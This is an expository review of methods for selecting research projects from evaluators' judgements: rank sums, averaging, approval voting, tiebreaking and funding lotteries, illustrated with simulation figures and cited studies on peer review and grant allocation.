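Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study counting wins without assuming anything about how the win probabilities arise. They define an item's score as its probability of beating an item drawn at random, and prove that counting wins finds the m items with the highest scores about as reliably as any method could. The items with the highest scores are not necessarily those of the highest quality, but they point out that the two orders agree when the probability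 of winning depends only on the difference in quality, through one increasing function. The formula above meets this condition if σ is the same for every project, but may not if σ varies.

Under the standard Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the probability of winning is a logistic function of the difference in quality, and the Borda order agrees with the model's own. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) shows that the longer the list, the smaller the departure from this model that can make the two orders disagree.

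Recovering exactly the right set is also very demanding. Its difficulty depends on the gap between the scores of the last project inside the budget and the first one outside it. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) finds the same dependence when evaluators rank only subsets of the list. In Shah and Wainwright's theorem, counting wins is almost certain to succeed if the gap is at least

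8 × √(log n/(n × number of rankings)).

Suppose there are 100 projects, and the tenth-best is one percentage point more likely than the eleventh-best to beat a randomly chosen rival. The guarantee then requires about 29,500 complete rankings. With three rankings, no method can guarantee an error rate below one in seven unless the gap is more than about 1.8 points. The theorem also treats every comparison as independent, but an evaluator who misjudges a project repeats that error in all 99 comparisons involving it. Real rankings therefore contain less information than the formula assumes. A funder can tolerate a slightly wrong set, however, because the tenth- and eleventh-best projects in Böttcher and Klingebiel's model differ in quality by only about 0.1 on average.

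### Finding the most likely best projects

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, an early social choice theorist, imagined voters who try to identify the best option but sometimes make mistakes. Each voter judges each pair of options correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half. Condorcet argued that an option that beats every other by a majority is the most likely to be the best.

Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that this isn't always true, and that Borda's rule gives a sharper estimate of the best option when voters are barely better than chance. Finding the most likely complete order requires a different method, whatever the noise level. That method, now known as the Kemeny rule, chooses the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. The option at the top of the most likely order need not be the one most likely to be best, because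 another option can come first in many orders that are individually less probable but together more probable.

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, extend Young's result from one winner to a set of any size. They start from EteRNA, an online game in which players design RNA molecules and vote on which few designs a laboratory should synthesise. They assume that every order is equally likely to be the true one before any votes are seen. In their model, each evaluator draws a ranking pair by pair, as Condorcet supposed, and starts again whenever the result contains a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a.

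In this model, the probability of the observed rankings, given a true order, is proportional to γ^d, where γ = (1 − p)/p and d is the number of pairwise judgements that contradict that order. To find how likely project a is to be the best, one adds γ^d over all the orders with a at the top.

When p is close to one half, γ equals 1 − ε for some tiny ε, and γ^d is approximately 1 − εd. The sum then depends only on the total of the d's. For any two projects other than a, half the orders put one of them first and half put the other first, so these pairs contribute the same total whichever project a is. The total therefore varies only with the number of comparisons that a lost. The project most likely to be the best is the one that lost the fewest comparisons, and this is the project with the highest rank sum.

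Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with enough noise, the m projects with the highest rank sums are the set most likely to contain the best project. They are also the set most likely to be exactly the true top m. The same approximation applies to portfolio value if each place in the true order has a fixed quality, because a project's expected quality then increases linearly with its rank sum.

In the proof, "enough noise" means an extreme amount, with γ above 1 − 2^(−Nn(n−1)/2). For three evaluators and three projects, p must be below about 0.5005. For three evaluators and 100 projects, p must match one half to more than 4,400 decimal places. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the same paper's simulations the Borda count also did well with less noise. With ten voters, ten alternatives and p = 0.55, it beat the other voting rules by a wide margin at including the best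 alternative, and its success rate was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. At p = 0.6 it still led, but by less, because most of the rules did well.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that, outside the very noisy case, finding the optimal set is NP-hard for any budget that funds at least one project but not all of them, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Checking every order is impractical even for 20 projects, which have more than two quintillion orders. Rank sums need only addition, so a committee can use them as a fast approximation when they are not exactly optimal.

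These theorems are consistent with the result that no rule can beat the mean under equal normal noise. Procaccia and colleagues look for the best rule that uses only rankings, whereas averaging also uses the distances between estimates. They also assume that evaluators are equally accurate on every project, so their model has no unfamiliar projects that a ranking would pull towards the middle.

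## Approval voting

In approval voting, evaluators vote yes or no on each project, which is simpler than ranking them all. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model, an evaluator votes yes when they perceive a project's quality as above zero. True qualities and errors are both symmetric around zero, so each evaluator approves about half of the 100 projects. Estimates of 0.1 and 9 both count as one vote.

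### A vote measures quality relative to noise

An evaluator approves a project when q plus the error exceeds zero. If the error has standard deviation σ, this happens with probability

Φ(q/σ),

which is also the share of the votes that the project can expect when every evaluator has the same σ. If σ is the same for every project too, the expected share depends only on quality, and a large enough panel would put the projects in their true order. If σ varies between projects, the vote count mixes a project's quality with how easy it is to judge:

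| True quality | σ = 1 | σ = 2.5 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 58% |
| 2 | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| 5 | 100% | 98% | 84% |

A project worth 1 that evaluators know well gets the same share of votes as a project worth 5 that they know badly. In the extreme case, with all three evaluators at position 5, a type 5 project worth 0.1 always gets three votes, while a type 10 project worth 5, the highest value in the model, gets three votes only 60% of the time. Summing ranks also disadvantages good unfamiliar projects, but it would at least leave the project worth 0.1 in the middle of the list.

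More evaluators with the same expertise would not solve this. Even an unlimited number of evaluators at position 5 would select the ten projects with the highest q/σ. A profitable project's chance of being selected is then proportional to its quality. The selected projects are worth 3.3 on average, compared with 4.46 for the ten best projects and 2.5 for profitable projects picked at random.

### Approving one project or choosing between two

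According to Böttcher and Klingebiel, Csaszar and Eggers found that majority voting usually beats averaging when an organisation approves projects one at a time. Csaszar and Eggers make a weaker claim in their own summary. Approving projects one at a time only requires deciding whether each project's quality is above zero, and yes-or-no votes suit that decision better than they suit picking the best ten.

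The same committee can be good at one task and bad at the other. Suppose evaluators at positions 0, 5 and 10 judge two type 5 projects, worth 1 and 4.5. The central evaluator makes no error and the outer two have σ = 5. These are the chances that each rule gets the answer right, with a coin toss deciding any tie:

| Task | Voting | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the project worth 1 | 82% | 66% |
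| Approve the project worth 4.5 | 97% | 97% |
| Choose the better of the two | 68% | 85% |

When the committee considers the project worth 1 on its own, the central evaluator always votes yes, and one more vote makes a majority. Under averaging, a large error by either outer evaluator can outweigh the central evaluator's correct estimate. But when the committee chooses between the projects, the central evaluator approves both, so those two votes cancel out and the choice depends on the outer evaluators, who know least. Averaging still uses the central evaluator's estimates of 1 and 4.5.

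Approval voting does better than averaging on single projects only because the evaluators differ in accuracy. If all three had the same σ, averaging would be better at both tasks.

### Where to set the threshold

Nothing requires evaluators to approve every project that they expect to be profitable. If they approve only projects that they perceive as better than some threshold c, the probability of approval becomes Φ((q − c)/σ). Here is the effect on projects worth 4.5 and 1 when σ = 2.5 for both:

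| Threshold | Approval probability, project worth 4.5 | Approval probability, project worth 1 | Chance that three evaluators choose the better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 89% |

At a threshold of zero, the better project nearly always gets all three votes, but the other one often does too. Averaging chooses correctly 96% of the time, and raising the threshold to 2 or 4 closes about half the gap between voting and averaging.

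A vote is most informative about projects close to the threshold. With normal errors and a known σ, a vote on a project exactly at the threshold gives 64% (2/π) as much statistical information about its quality as the evaluator's numerical estimate. For a project 1.8 standard deviations above the threshold, such as the one worth 4.5 in the first row, the figure is 18%. The threshold should therefore be near the quality of the last project the budget can cover, which is about 4 if the budget covers ten projects and 2 if it covers thirty.

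Setting the threshold at this funding line has another advantage. The approval probability Φ((q − c)/σ) is above one half exactly when q is above c, however large σ is. A very large panel would therefore give a majority to every project above the line and to none below it, even under unequal noise, which summing ranks does not guarantee.

With three evaluators, though, a high threshold can help the wrong projects. Noise pulls vote shares towards one half, much as it pulls rank scores towards the middle, so projects below the threshold gain votes. Nine out of ten projects are below a threshold of 4. An evaluator at position 5 never approves a type 5 project worth 3.9, but approves a worthless type 10 project 21% of the time. Raising the threshold therefore brings back some of averaging's tendency to favour overestimated projects.

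### Approving exactly m projects

Under m-approval, each evaluator approves exactly as many projects as the budget can cover, though an organisation may not know that number in advance. Böttcher and Klingebiel suggest this method as a partial remedy for voting's weakness under tight budgets, but they do not simulate it. It should separate projects better near the top of the list and worse near the bottom.

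The threshold then adjusts to the budget without anyone having to calculate it, and generous evaluators cannot approve more projects than strict ones. No more than m projects can receive every evaluator's vote, so a project with unanimous support is always funded. But an evaluator with ten approvals gives no more support to their eleventh choice than to their hundredth, and three such evaluators can support at most 30 of 100 projects. At least 70 projects then receive no votes and cannot be ranked against each other.

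The limit also applies to perceived quality, and the highest perceived values are inflated. In the model, an evaluator at position 5 perceives about ten of the 100 projects as worth more than 5, although none is. Approving ten projects is therefore like using a threshold of about 5, whereas a threshold of 4 would produce about 16 approvals. A type 5 project worth 4.5 is in this evaluator's top ten only about 17% of the time. A type 10 project is in the top ten 46% of the time if it has the same quality, and 16% of the time even if it is worthless.

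It can therefore help to let evaluators approve more than m projects. Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, study how many approvals identify a set of winners with the fewest voters. To separate two candidates, only voters who approve exactly one of them are useful. If a fraction a of voters approve only the better candidate and a smaller fraction b approve only the worse one, the probability of getting the pair wrong falls with the number of voters roughly as

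[1 − (√a − √b)²]^N.

Garg and colleagues analyze approval voting under the Mallows model, in which each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of one true order, and rankings that reverse more pairs of candidates are less likely. With little noise, voters should approve as many candidates as there are places to fill. With extreme noise and 50 candidates, they should approve 25, even if only one can win.

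The theorem of Procaccia and colleagues on very noisy rankings helps explain this. If summing ranks is the best method when noise is extreme, the best approval ballot should be the one most like a full ranking. On a list of 100, a ballot approving the top half correlates with the full ranking at 0.87, compared with only 0.52 for a ballot approving the top ten.

Garg and colleagues also used ballots from participatory budgeting elections, in which residents choose public projects. These voters had ranked their favourites, so the researchers could reconstruct how each would have voted with fewer approvals. In a 2016 election in Boston, a sample of 400 voters with one approval each would have missed the overall winner 20% of the time, compared with 0.1% if each had approved two or three projects. Across their data, choosing about four winners from more than ten candidates called for roughly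 six approvals per voter. The cities typically allowed four or five, even though they might fund six to ten projects.

The correct answer in these tests was the result with all votes counted, so they measure how quickly a sample reproduces an electorate's choice, not whether that choice is good. The advice to approve more projects when noise is high should carry over to a funding committee, but the numbers may not, because the Mallows model doesn't account for projects that evaluators are unfamiliar with, and three evaluators are far fewer than 400 voters.

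### When voting does relatively well

Voting loses less when most projects are close to the threshold. When Böttcher and Klingebiel drew qualities from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cut off at −5 and 5, voting did substantially better than with uniform qualities. They explain that the main task is then to detect whether a project has positive value. More precisely, the funding line is closer to zero, since the tenth-best of 100 projects is worth only about 1.3, compared with 4 under the uniform distribution. With σ = 2.5, a vote on that project contains about 58% as much information as an estimate, up from 24%. A larger budget has a similar effect. The thirtieth-best project in the uniform model is worth 2, and a vote on it contains about 50% as much information as an estimate.

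Voting also limits the damage from poorly qualified evaluators, because even a large error can change a project's vote count by only one. Böttcher and Klingebiel find that voting can match averaging when knowledge breadth and the budget are both large. A distant evaluator's votes are still poor evidence. An evaluator at position 0 approves a type 10 project worth 4.5 about 67% of the time and a worthless one 50% of the time. The rank sum also caps such errors, without reducing the better evaluators' judgements to a yes or no.

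### Recovering a true set from approvals

The research on approval ballots mostly starts from ballots that voters have already cast and looks for the best way to combine them. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2022), in *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic*, assume that some fixed set of candidates really are the winners, such as the three papers that deserve a prize. Each voter approves every true winner with probability p and every other candidate with a lower probability r. Compared with no approval, an approval from this voter raises the logarithm of the odds that a candidate is a winner by

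ln[p(1 − r)/(r(1 − p))].

This is the weight to give each of the voter's approvals. If the number of winners is fixed at m and all candidates are equally likely to be winners beforehand, the most probable set of winners is the m candidates with the highest weighted totals. A voter with p = 0.7 and r = 0.4 has a weight of 1.25. A voter with p = 0.9 and r = 0.1 has a weight of 4.39, about three and a half times as much, and one who approves winners and losers equally often has a weight of zero. When all voters have the same weight, simply counting approvals is optimal. *Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* (2020) proves this for the special case where r = 1 − p and p is above one half.

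Allouche and colleagues do not need to know the weights in advance if the voters answer a series of similar questions. Their algorithm estimates the winners, uses them to estimate each voter's reliability, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A committee that meets regularly could in principle do the same, though p and r would have to stay roughly the same from one meeting to the next.

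The theorem shows how to use approvals, but not whether they are the right thing to collect. It also treats all true winners alike, although some projects are better than others. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model, evaluators try to approve the 50 or so projects worth more than zero, but the organisation wants the best ten. Allouche and colleagues let some voters be more reliable than others, but assume that each voter is equally reliable on every candidate. When noise is unequal, an approval of a familiar project is different evidence from an approval of an unfamiliar one, but a plain count gives them the same weight.

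Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, consider voters who must each approve the same number of alternatives. They find that the alternative with the most approvals is generally the one most likely to be the best, but they also identify situations in which it is not.

When voters can choose how many alternatives to approve, the number they approve may be informative. In *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021) study questions with one correct answer, where a voter who knows the answer approves one option and an unsure voter approves several. They used three existing datasets in which people identified animals, textures or languages in images. Approvals on shorter ballots were more often correct, even after adjusting for the number of options approved. Weighting each approval by one over the number of options approved on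 that ballot gave slightly better results than plain counting, especially with few voters. A second method, which estimated each voter's reliability from ballot size, did clearly better on animals and languages but not on textures.

These weights suit project selection less well. An evaluator who approves 60 of 100 projects may be unsure, may have a low threshold, or may have correctly noticed that many of the projects are good. The paper acknowledges that the method can also backfire if confident novices approve few options while cautious experts approve many.

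### Votes that express taste

All of this work assumes a common truth that voters perceive with error. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, study voters who make no errors but want different things. Each voter's utilities for the candidates add up to 1, and voters report only which candidates have utilities above one or more fixed thresholds. A rule's "distortion" is the largest factor by which the voters' total utility from its choice can fall short of the maximum possible.

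Their deterministic rule gives each candidate the lowest utility consistent with each voter's report and selects the set with the highest total. With n candidates and t well-chosen thresholds, its distortion is at most 2(2n)^(1/t). For 100 candidates, the bound is 400 with one threshold, about 28 with two and about 12 with three. These are worst-case guarantees, so typical losses may be much smaller. If the lowest threshold is too high, however, any deterministic rule can have unlimited distortion, because every candidate may fall below that threshold, leaving no information in the ballots to compare them.

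A funding committee could likewise learn more by asking for several grades instead of a yes or no. But the distortion bounds do not show how well such grades would recover true quality, because Latifian and colleagues treat disagreement between voters as differing interests, not error.

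## Ties and how they are broken

Two projects tie when they receive the same total. A tie matters only when the budget covers some of the tied projects but not all of them. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model, a random draw then decides which of them are funded. How often such ties occur depends largely on how many different totals a rule can produce.

With N evaluators, a project can get anywhere from 0 to N votes, so there are N + 1 possible vote totals. Under the rank sum each evaluator gives a project between 0 and n − 1 points, which allows N(n − 1) + 1 totals. An average of unrestricted estimates can take any value, so exact ties almost never happen. These are the numbers for three evaluators:

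| Rule | One evaluator's contribution | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Rank sum, everyone ranks 100 projects | 0 to 99 | 298 |
| Rank sum, everyone ranks a batch of ten | 0 to 9 | 28 |
| Average of whole-number scores from 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 28 |
| Average of unrestricted estimates | any number | no limit |

### What random draws cost approval voting

In Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations, an average of 31 of the 100 projects receive all three votes when knowledge breadth (β) is zero. The average falls to 28 at β = 2.5 and 23 at β = 5, because evaluators with different expertise agree less often. If the budget covers ten projects, they are drawn at random from those with unanimous support. At β = 0, each project in the draw has about a one-in-three chance of being funded.

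The loss is easiest to calculate when evaluators make no errors. They then approve every project worth more than zero, so about 50 of the 100 projects tie with three votes each. The qualities of these projects are spread evenly between 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so ten drawn at random are worth about 25. The maximum is 44.6, so the committee loses 44% of the attainable value even though its members judge every project correctly. The standard deviation between draws is about 4, so the same votes could easily produce a portfolio worth 21 or 29.

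A larger budget reduces the loss. Thirty projects drawn from the same 50 are worth about 75, compared with a maximum of 104, and a budget for 50 almost eliminates the loss.

Oddly, approval voting can do better when the evaluators make some errors. Suppose every project has σ = 2.5. A project worth 4.5 then gets all three votes 90% of the time, but a project worth 0.5 gets them only 19% of the time. Without noise, both would always get three votes. The errors make weak projects drop out of the draw more often than strong ones:

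| Noise, σ, the same for every project | Projects with three votes | Their average quality | Value of ten drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 42 | 2.9 | 29 |
| 2.5 | 29 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 5 | 19 | 2.6 | 26 |

This works only because the evaluators' errors are independent, so a weak project needs three separate favorable errors to get the three votes that a strong project can get without any. If all three evaluators made the same error, or if there were only one evaluator, noise would just make the selection worse. In the model itself, where noise varies between projects, the unanimously approved projects at β = 0 average about 2.85, so ten of them are worth about 28.5.

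This is no reason to prefer careless evaluators. Averaging falls from 44.6 to about 39 when σ rises from 0 to 2.5, though it stays well ahead of voting's 30. A committee that wants fewer unanimous votes can get them with a smaller loss of performance by raising the approval threshold towards the funding line.

### When rank sums tie

Evaluators who make no errors submit identical rankings, and with 100 projects the totals are 297, 294, 291 and so on, with no ties. Errors make the rankings differ, so totals can tie. If the 100 totals were independent and equally likely to take any of the 298 possible values, about 17 of the 4,950 pairs of projects would tie.

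Most of these ties don't affect which projects are funded. If there is money for ten projects, a draw is needed only when a tie spans tenth and eleventh place, and that tie would usually involve two or three projects, not 31. The draw also does little harm, because projects with equal rank sums on the same list have had similar support from the same evaluators.

Ties are a bigger problem when each evaluator ranks only a batch of ten. There are only 28 possible totals for 100 projects, so many must tie. Equal totals are also weaker evidence of equal quality, because a project's points depend on the other nine projects in its batch. Suppose that ten panels of three error-free evaluators each rank a different batch. The best project in every batch gets 27 points and the second-best gets 24. An organisation with money for 15 projects funds the ten winners and then has to choose five of the ten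 runners-up at random. The runners-up are worth 3.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and five picked at random are worth about 0.8 less per project than the best five. Böttcher and Klingebiel find that such random draws weaken the rank sum relative to averaging when evaluators work in batches.

### Scores on short scales

Averaging avoids ties only if evaluators report fine-grained numbers, which they rarely do. Three whole-number scores from 1 to 10 have 28 possible totals, the same number as three ranks in a batch of ten. Three scores on a five-point scale have 13 possible totals.

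Reviewers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2016 gave the same score to more than 30% of the pairs of papers they scored, according to an analysis cited by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review*. A longer scale may not solve this, because people have a limited ability to express their opinions as precise numbers. Liu and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to rank the papers as well, which takes little extra time once they have read them.

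Their method replaces each reported score z with an adjusted score y, under two constraints. The adjusted score must stay within half a point of the reported one, so a 7 can become anything from 6.5 to 7.5. It must also follow the reviewer's own ranking, so if a reviewer gave two papers a 7 but ranked one higher, that paper gets the higher adjusted score. Among all the scores that meet these conditions, the method picks the ones that minimise

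Σ(y − ȳ)² + λΣ(y − z)²,

where ȳ is the mean adjusted score of the same paper. The first sum pulls reviewers of the same paper towards each other and the second keeps scores close to what the reviewers reported. The weight λ sets the balance. To choose it, the method makes the reported scores even coarser and checks which λ best recovers them.

In one example, two papers each receive one 6 and two 7s, so both average 6.67. Their adjusted averages are 6.39 and 6.71, which breaks the tie without a random draw.

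Liu and colleagues tested the method on 426 papers from the ICLR 2017 conference. They took the original ten-point scores as the truth, compressed them to five points and tried to recover the original order. The share of tied pairs fell from 32.2% to under 3.4%, and the ranking error was about 30% lower than under the best alternative they tried. But the test favoured the method. ICLR had not collected rankings, so Liu and colleagues derived them from the scores they were trying to recover, whereas real rankings would contain mistakes of their own. The test also measures how well the method recovers reviewers' opinions, which may differ from the quality of the papers.

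Their simulations show a milder version of the noise effect seen in approval voting. Of the rounded scores, 11.1% tied when reviewers' errors had a standard deviation of 1, and 12.4% tied when it was 0.1. The unadjusted scores recovered the order slightly less well when the errors were smaller, because more of them tied.

Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to grant review assessments*, instead combine scores and rankings in a statistical model. In one example, 16 judges score three proposals from 0 (best) to 4. Half give the first two proposals a 0 and half give them both a 1, so the two tie at an average of 0.5. All 16 judges rank the first above the second, but rankings alone cannot show how close the two are. Using both, the model puts the first proposal ahead by 0.00000001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Gallo and colleagues allow a judge's scores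 and ranking to contradict each other, which they say happens often. They also tried the approach with a real grant panel, whose members scored the proposals as usual and then ranked only their top six.

### Choosing a tiebreaker

Breaking a tie at random does not worsen the selection if the committee has already used everything it knows about the tied projects. In the error-free example, the random draw made the selection much worse than it could have been because the evaluators knew much more than their votes showed. Other tiebreakers recover some of that knowledge.

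A second vote helps only if it uses a different threshold. If the error-free evaluators vote again on whether each project is profitable, they approve the same 50. If they vote instead on whether it is worth more than 2.5, about 25 projects remain, averaging 3.75, and ten drawn from these are worth 37.5 in total. A third vote with the threshold at 3.75 raises the total to about 43. Each round roughly halves the field, so with enough rounds a committee can get close to the ceiling without scoring any project.

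Breaking ties by mean score reaches the full 44.6 at once when there are no errors. With errors, this method combines voting and averaging. The vote screens out any project that an evaluator dislikes, and the mean orders the rest. The screen gives some protection against wild estimates. With all evaluators at position 5, a worthless type 10 project averages more than 4 in about 8% of cases, but it both averages more than 4 and receives three approvals in only about 6%. The screen also removes some excellent projects in unfamiliar fields. An organisation that has collected scores could skip the vote and average them from the start.

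The committee could also defer to the evaluator whose expertise best fits each tied project. This is a poor idea when the evaluators all have the same expertise, since one estimate is noisier than the mean of three. But with evaluators at 0, 5 and 10, deferring is more accurate than averaging. The error in the mean then has a standard deviation between 2.4 and 3.7, depending on the project, while the standard deviation of the nearest evaluator's error is always smaller and at most 2.5. To use this method, the organisation has to know which evaluator is nearest.

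A more popular idea is to favour projects that one evaluator strongly supports. Some funders, including the Danish foundation Villum Fonden since 2017, give each reviewer a "golden ticket" that can secure money for a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind this on papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. In one test, which comes close to comparing tiebreakers, Wang paired papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and the same mean score, but only one of which had a reviewer who scored it at or above the estimated bar for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the paper with the enthusiastic reviewer was only 0.17 percentile points higher in citations, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 2.8.

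A single high score appears to add little information once the mean is known. But this finding concerns average citations, and supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs, which an average can miss. Reviewers with a real golden ticket might also use knowledge that their scores do not reflect.

### Lotteries near the funding line

Some funders deliberately use random draws. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* describes the usual form, in which reviewers first set aside the proposals that are clearly fundable or clearly not, and a draw decides among the rest. According to the article, funders' strongest motive is fairness, but they also want to save time and break deadlocks in panels.

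The procedures differ in how much they leave to chance. In the simplest procedure, the funder sets a minimum standard and draws at random from all the proposals that meet it. The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced a scheme of this kind in 2013, as *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* recounts. The British charity Wellcome limited the draw to a middle group. A committee sorted applications into gold, silver and bronze, as the charity describes in *The Luck of the Draw*. Gold applications had priority for funding, bronze ones did not, and a computer script chose randomly among the silver ones.

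A lottery among all projects above a minimum standard works like approval voting when more projects are approved unanimously than there are places. It therefore has the same weakness, and with error-free evaluators and a standard of zero it would produce 25 out of a possible 44.6. A draw close to the funding line loses much less. Suppose a budget covers ten projects, and the committee funds the top seven and draws the last three from those ranked eighth to thirteenth. Even if the committee's ranking were perfect, the draw would lose only about 0.45, or 1% of the maximum, because neighbouring projects differ so little.

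The Swiss National Science Foundation has a statistical procedure for deciding which proposals are close enough to the funding line to enter a lottery. Heyard and colleagues use a model to estimate each proposal's expected rank. If there is money for m proposals, they draw a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the m-th. They then compute an interval around each proposal's rank that, according to the model, has a 50% probability of containing the true rank. A proposal is funded if its whole interval lies on the better side of the line, rejected if it lies on the worse side, and entered in the lottery if the interval crosses the line.

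The draws were small. Heyard and colleagues applied the procedure to five fellowship panels from February 2020, and three needed no draw. In medicine, the procedure funded five of the 14 proposals under discussion, rejected five and left four in a draw for two places. The science and engineering panel also had four proposals competing for two places. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) applied the procedure to 353 Swiss project grants. It funded 99 outright and put 13 into a draw for the last seven places.

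These numbers are low largely because of the 50% interval. Heyard and colleagues call this interval "a political choice" that keeps the groups small, since lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval would be wider, so more proposals would go to the draw.

They also tested the ranking in a simulation with 50 proposals and ten assessors, where they knew the true order. The mean squared error of a proposal's rank was 4.31 with plain averages and between 3.5 and 3.8 with different versions of their model, so the typical error fell from 2.1 places to about 1.9. This fairly modest improvement is evidence for the ranking, but it does not show whether the lottery helps.

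Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder has a complete probability model of quality and scores, some choice without a draw always has the highest expected value under that model. This is because the expected value of a lottery is a weighted average of the expected values of the portfolios it might select, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. A funder who trusts the Swiss model should therefore fund the m proposals with the highest expected quality, without a draw.

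Drawing lots needs a different justification. Goldberg and colleagues suppose that the funder has a range of plausible quality for each proposal but cannot say how likely the different values are. The funder wants to include as many of the true top m as possible under the worst order that the ranges allow. If two proposals have overlapping ranges and the funder can afford only one, whichever it rejects could be the better one. A definite choice therefore guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin guarantees a 50% chance of funding the better proposal.

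Their algorithm, MERIT, extends this to long lists. It looks for the selection probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, adding up to m, that maximise

min over all possible orders of Σpᵢ, summed over the top m in that order.

MERIT then adjusts the probabilities so that no proposal is funded ahead of one whose range lies entirely above its own, and makes the draw. A simple draw above a threshold lacks this safeguard, so it can pick a clearly weaker proposal over a clearly stronger one. Unlike the Swiss rule, MERIT can give proposals different chances of being funded. It ran in less than five minutes on a laptop for more than 11,000 candidates.

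In simulations based on a model like the Swiss one, MERIT, the Swiss lottery and selection without a draw all selected about the same share of the true top proposals. On the worst-case measure, where 1 means selecting the entire top group, MERIT beat the Swiss rule by up to 0.19. MERIT optimises the worst case, so it was bound to win that comparison. Still, the results suggest that a funder can get this protection with little loss in average performance.

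The protection depends heavily on where the ranges come from. MERIT put 3.4% of the Swiss proposals into the draw when the ranges came from the Swiss model, and 26.9% when any missing score could take any value on the scale. The method also doesn't account for how much two ranges overlap, so it treats proposals whose ranges barely touch as if nothing were known about which is better. It counts how many of the top m get funded, not how much the funded projects are worth. Goldberg and colleagues accept that a funder with a trustworthy model may do better without a draw.

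In a lottery near the funding line, a proposal's chance can also fall when there is money for more proposals. Suppose proposal 1 is clearly better than proposals 3 and 4, but proposal 2 has such a wide range that it could be better or worse than any of them. If there is money for one, the best proposal must be 1 or 2, so each gets a 50% chance. If there is money for two, proposal 1 is certain to be in the top two, and the other could be 2, 3 or 4, so proposal 2's chance drops to one in three. This happens under both the Swiss rule and MERIT. In the Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 would have lowered some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this and still be optimal in the worst case.

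The better scores predict success near the line, the more information a random draw discards. In Wang's data, choosing extra papers by mean score beat a random draw from all the rejected papers by 6.6 to 10.7 citation percentile points. This is evidence against wide lotteries, but the rejected papers included some far below the line, and Wang could find later citations for only 69.8% of them. Wang also describes a natural experiment closer to the line. In 2009, stimulus money allowed the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund 165 grants that ranked too low to be funded otherwise. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above the line. This does not prove that the two groups were equally good, but it gives little reason to defend the exact order of proposals near the line.

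Applicants seem to accept draws that follow a review. Wang cites a survey in which applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured randomisation by about two to one. They are more divided when the draw comes first. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) examines a German programme that draws lots before review, and finds that 49.6% of applicants favour this approach and 47.8% prefer the conventional one. Drawing first saves reviewers' time but eliminates some good projects before anyone reads them. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model, discarding half of the 100 projects at random would lower the ceiling for a budget of ten from 44.6 to 39.2, but the same reviewing effort could then give each remaining project twice as many evaluations.

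## Which rule selects the better portfolio

When three evaluators choose ten projects out of 100, the rank sum usually selects a more valuable portfolio than averaging, and approval voting comes well behind both. Böttcher and Klingebiel found this in simulations that varied the knowledge breadth, β, from 0 to 5, and they repeated the comparison with a budget for 30 projects. The larger budget helped voting, and at small values of β it brought averaging closer to the rank sum. (Delegation beats all three rules once β exceeds about 2, provided that every project reaches the right expert.)

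### How large the gaps are

Böttcher and Klingebiel plot the portfolio values without listing them. At β = 0, where all three evaluators stand at position 5, the model's formulas give these approximate values:

| Selection method, β = 0 | Budget for 10 | Budget for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's estimates | 29 | 78 |
| Approval voting | 28.5 | 83 |
| Averaging | 37.5 | 92 |
| Rank sum | 38.5 | 92 |
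| Averages shrunk with every σ known | 39.5 | 92.5 |
| Seeing every true quality | 44.6 | 104 |

No rule can get more out of the estimates than shrinkage with every σ known, so the fifth row shows the most by which the rank sum could beat averaging. With a budget for ten projects, that maximum is about 2 units. The rank sum achieves roughly half of it, a lead of less than 3% of the portfolio's value. Voting trails averaging by 9 units, and three evaluators who vote do no better than one who reports numbers. An organisation that currently counts votes would gain much more by switching to either scores or ranks than by choosing the better of the two.

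With a budget for 30 projects, even perfect shrinkage improves on averaging by only about half a unit, so the rank sum can gain almost nothing over averaging at β = 0.

Averaging gets worse as the evaluators spread out, and at β = 5 the ten projects it selects are worth only about 32. Böttcher and Klingebiel find that the rank sum is ahead at this breadth too.

They also report that, for β = 0 and a budget of ten, the rank sum funds the best project about 63% of the time and averaging 58%. They conclude that ranking is particularly good at finding projects of extreme quality.

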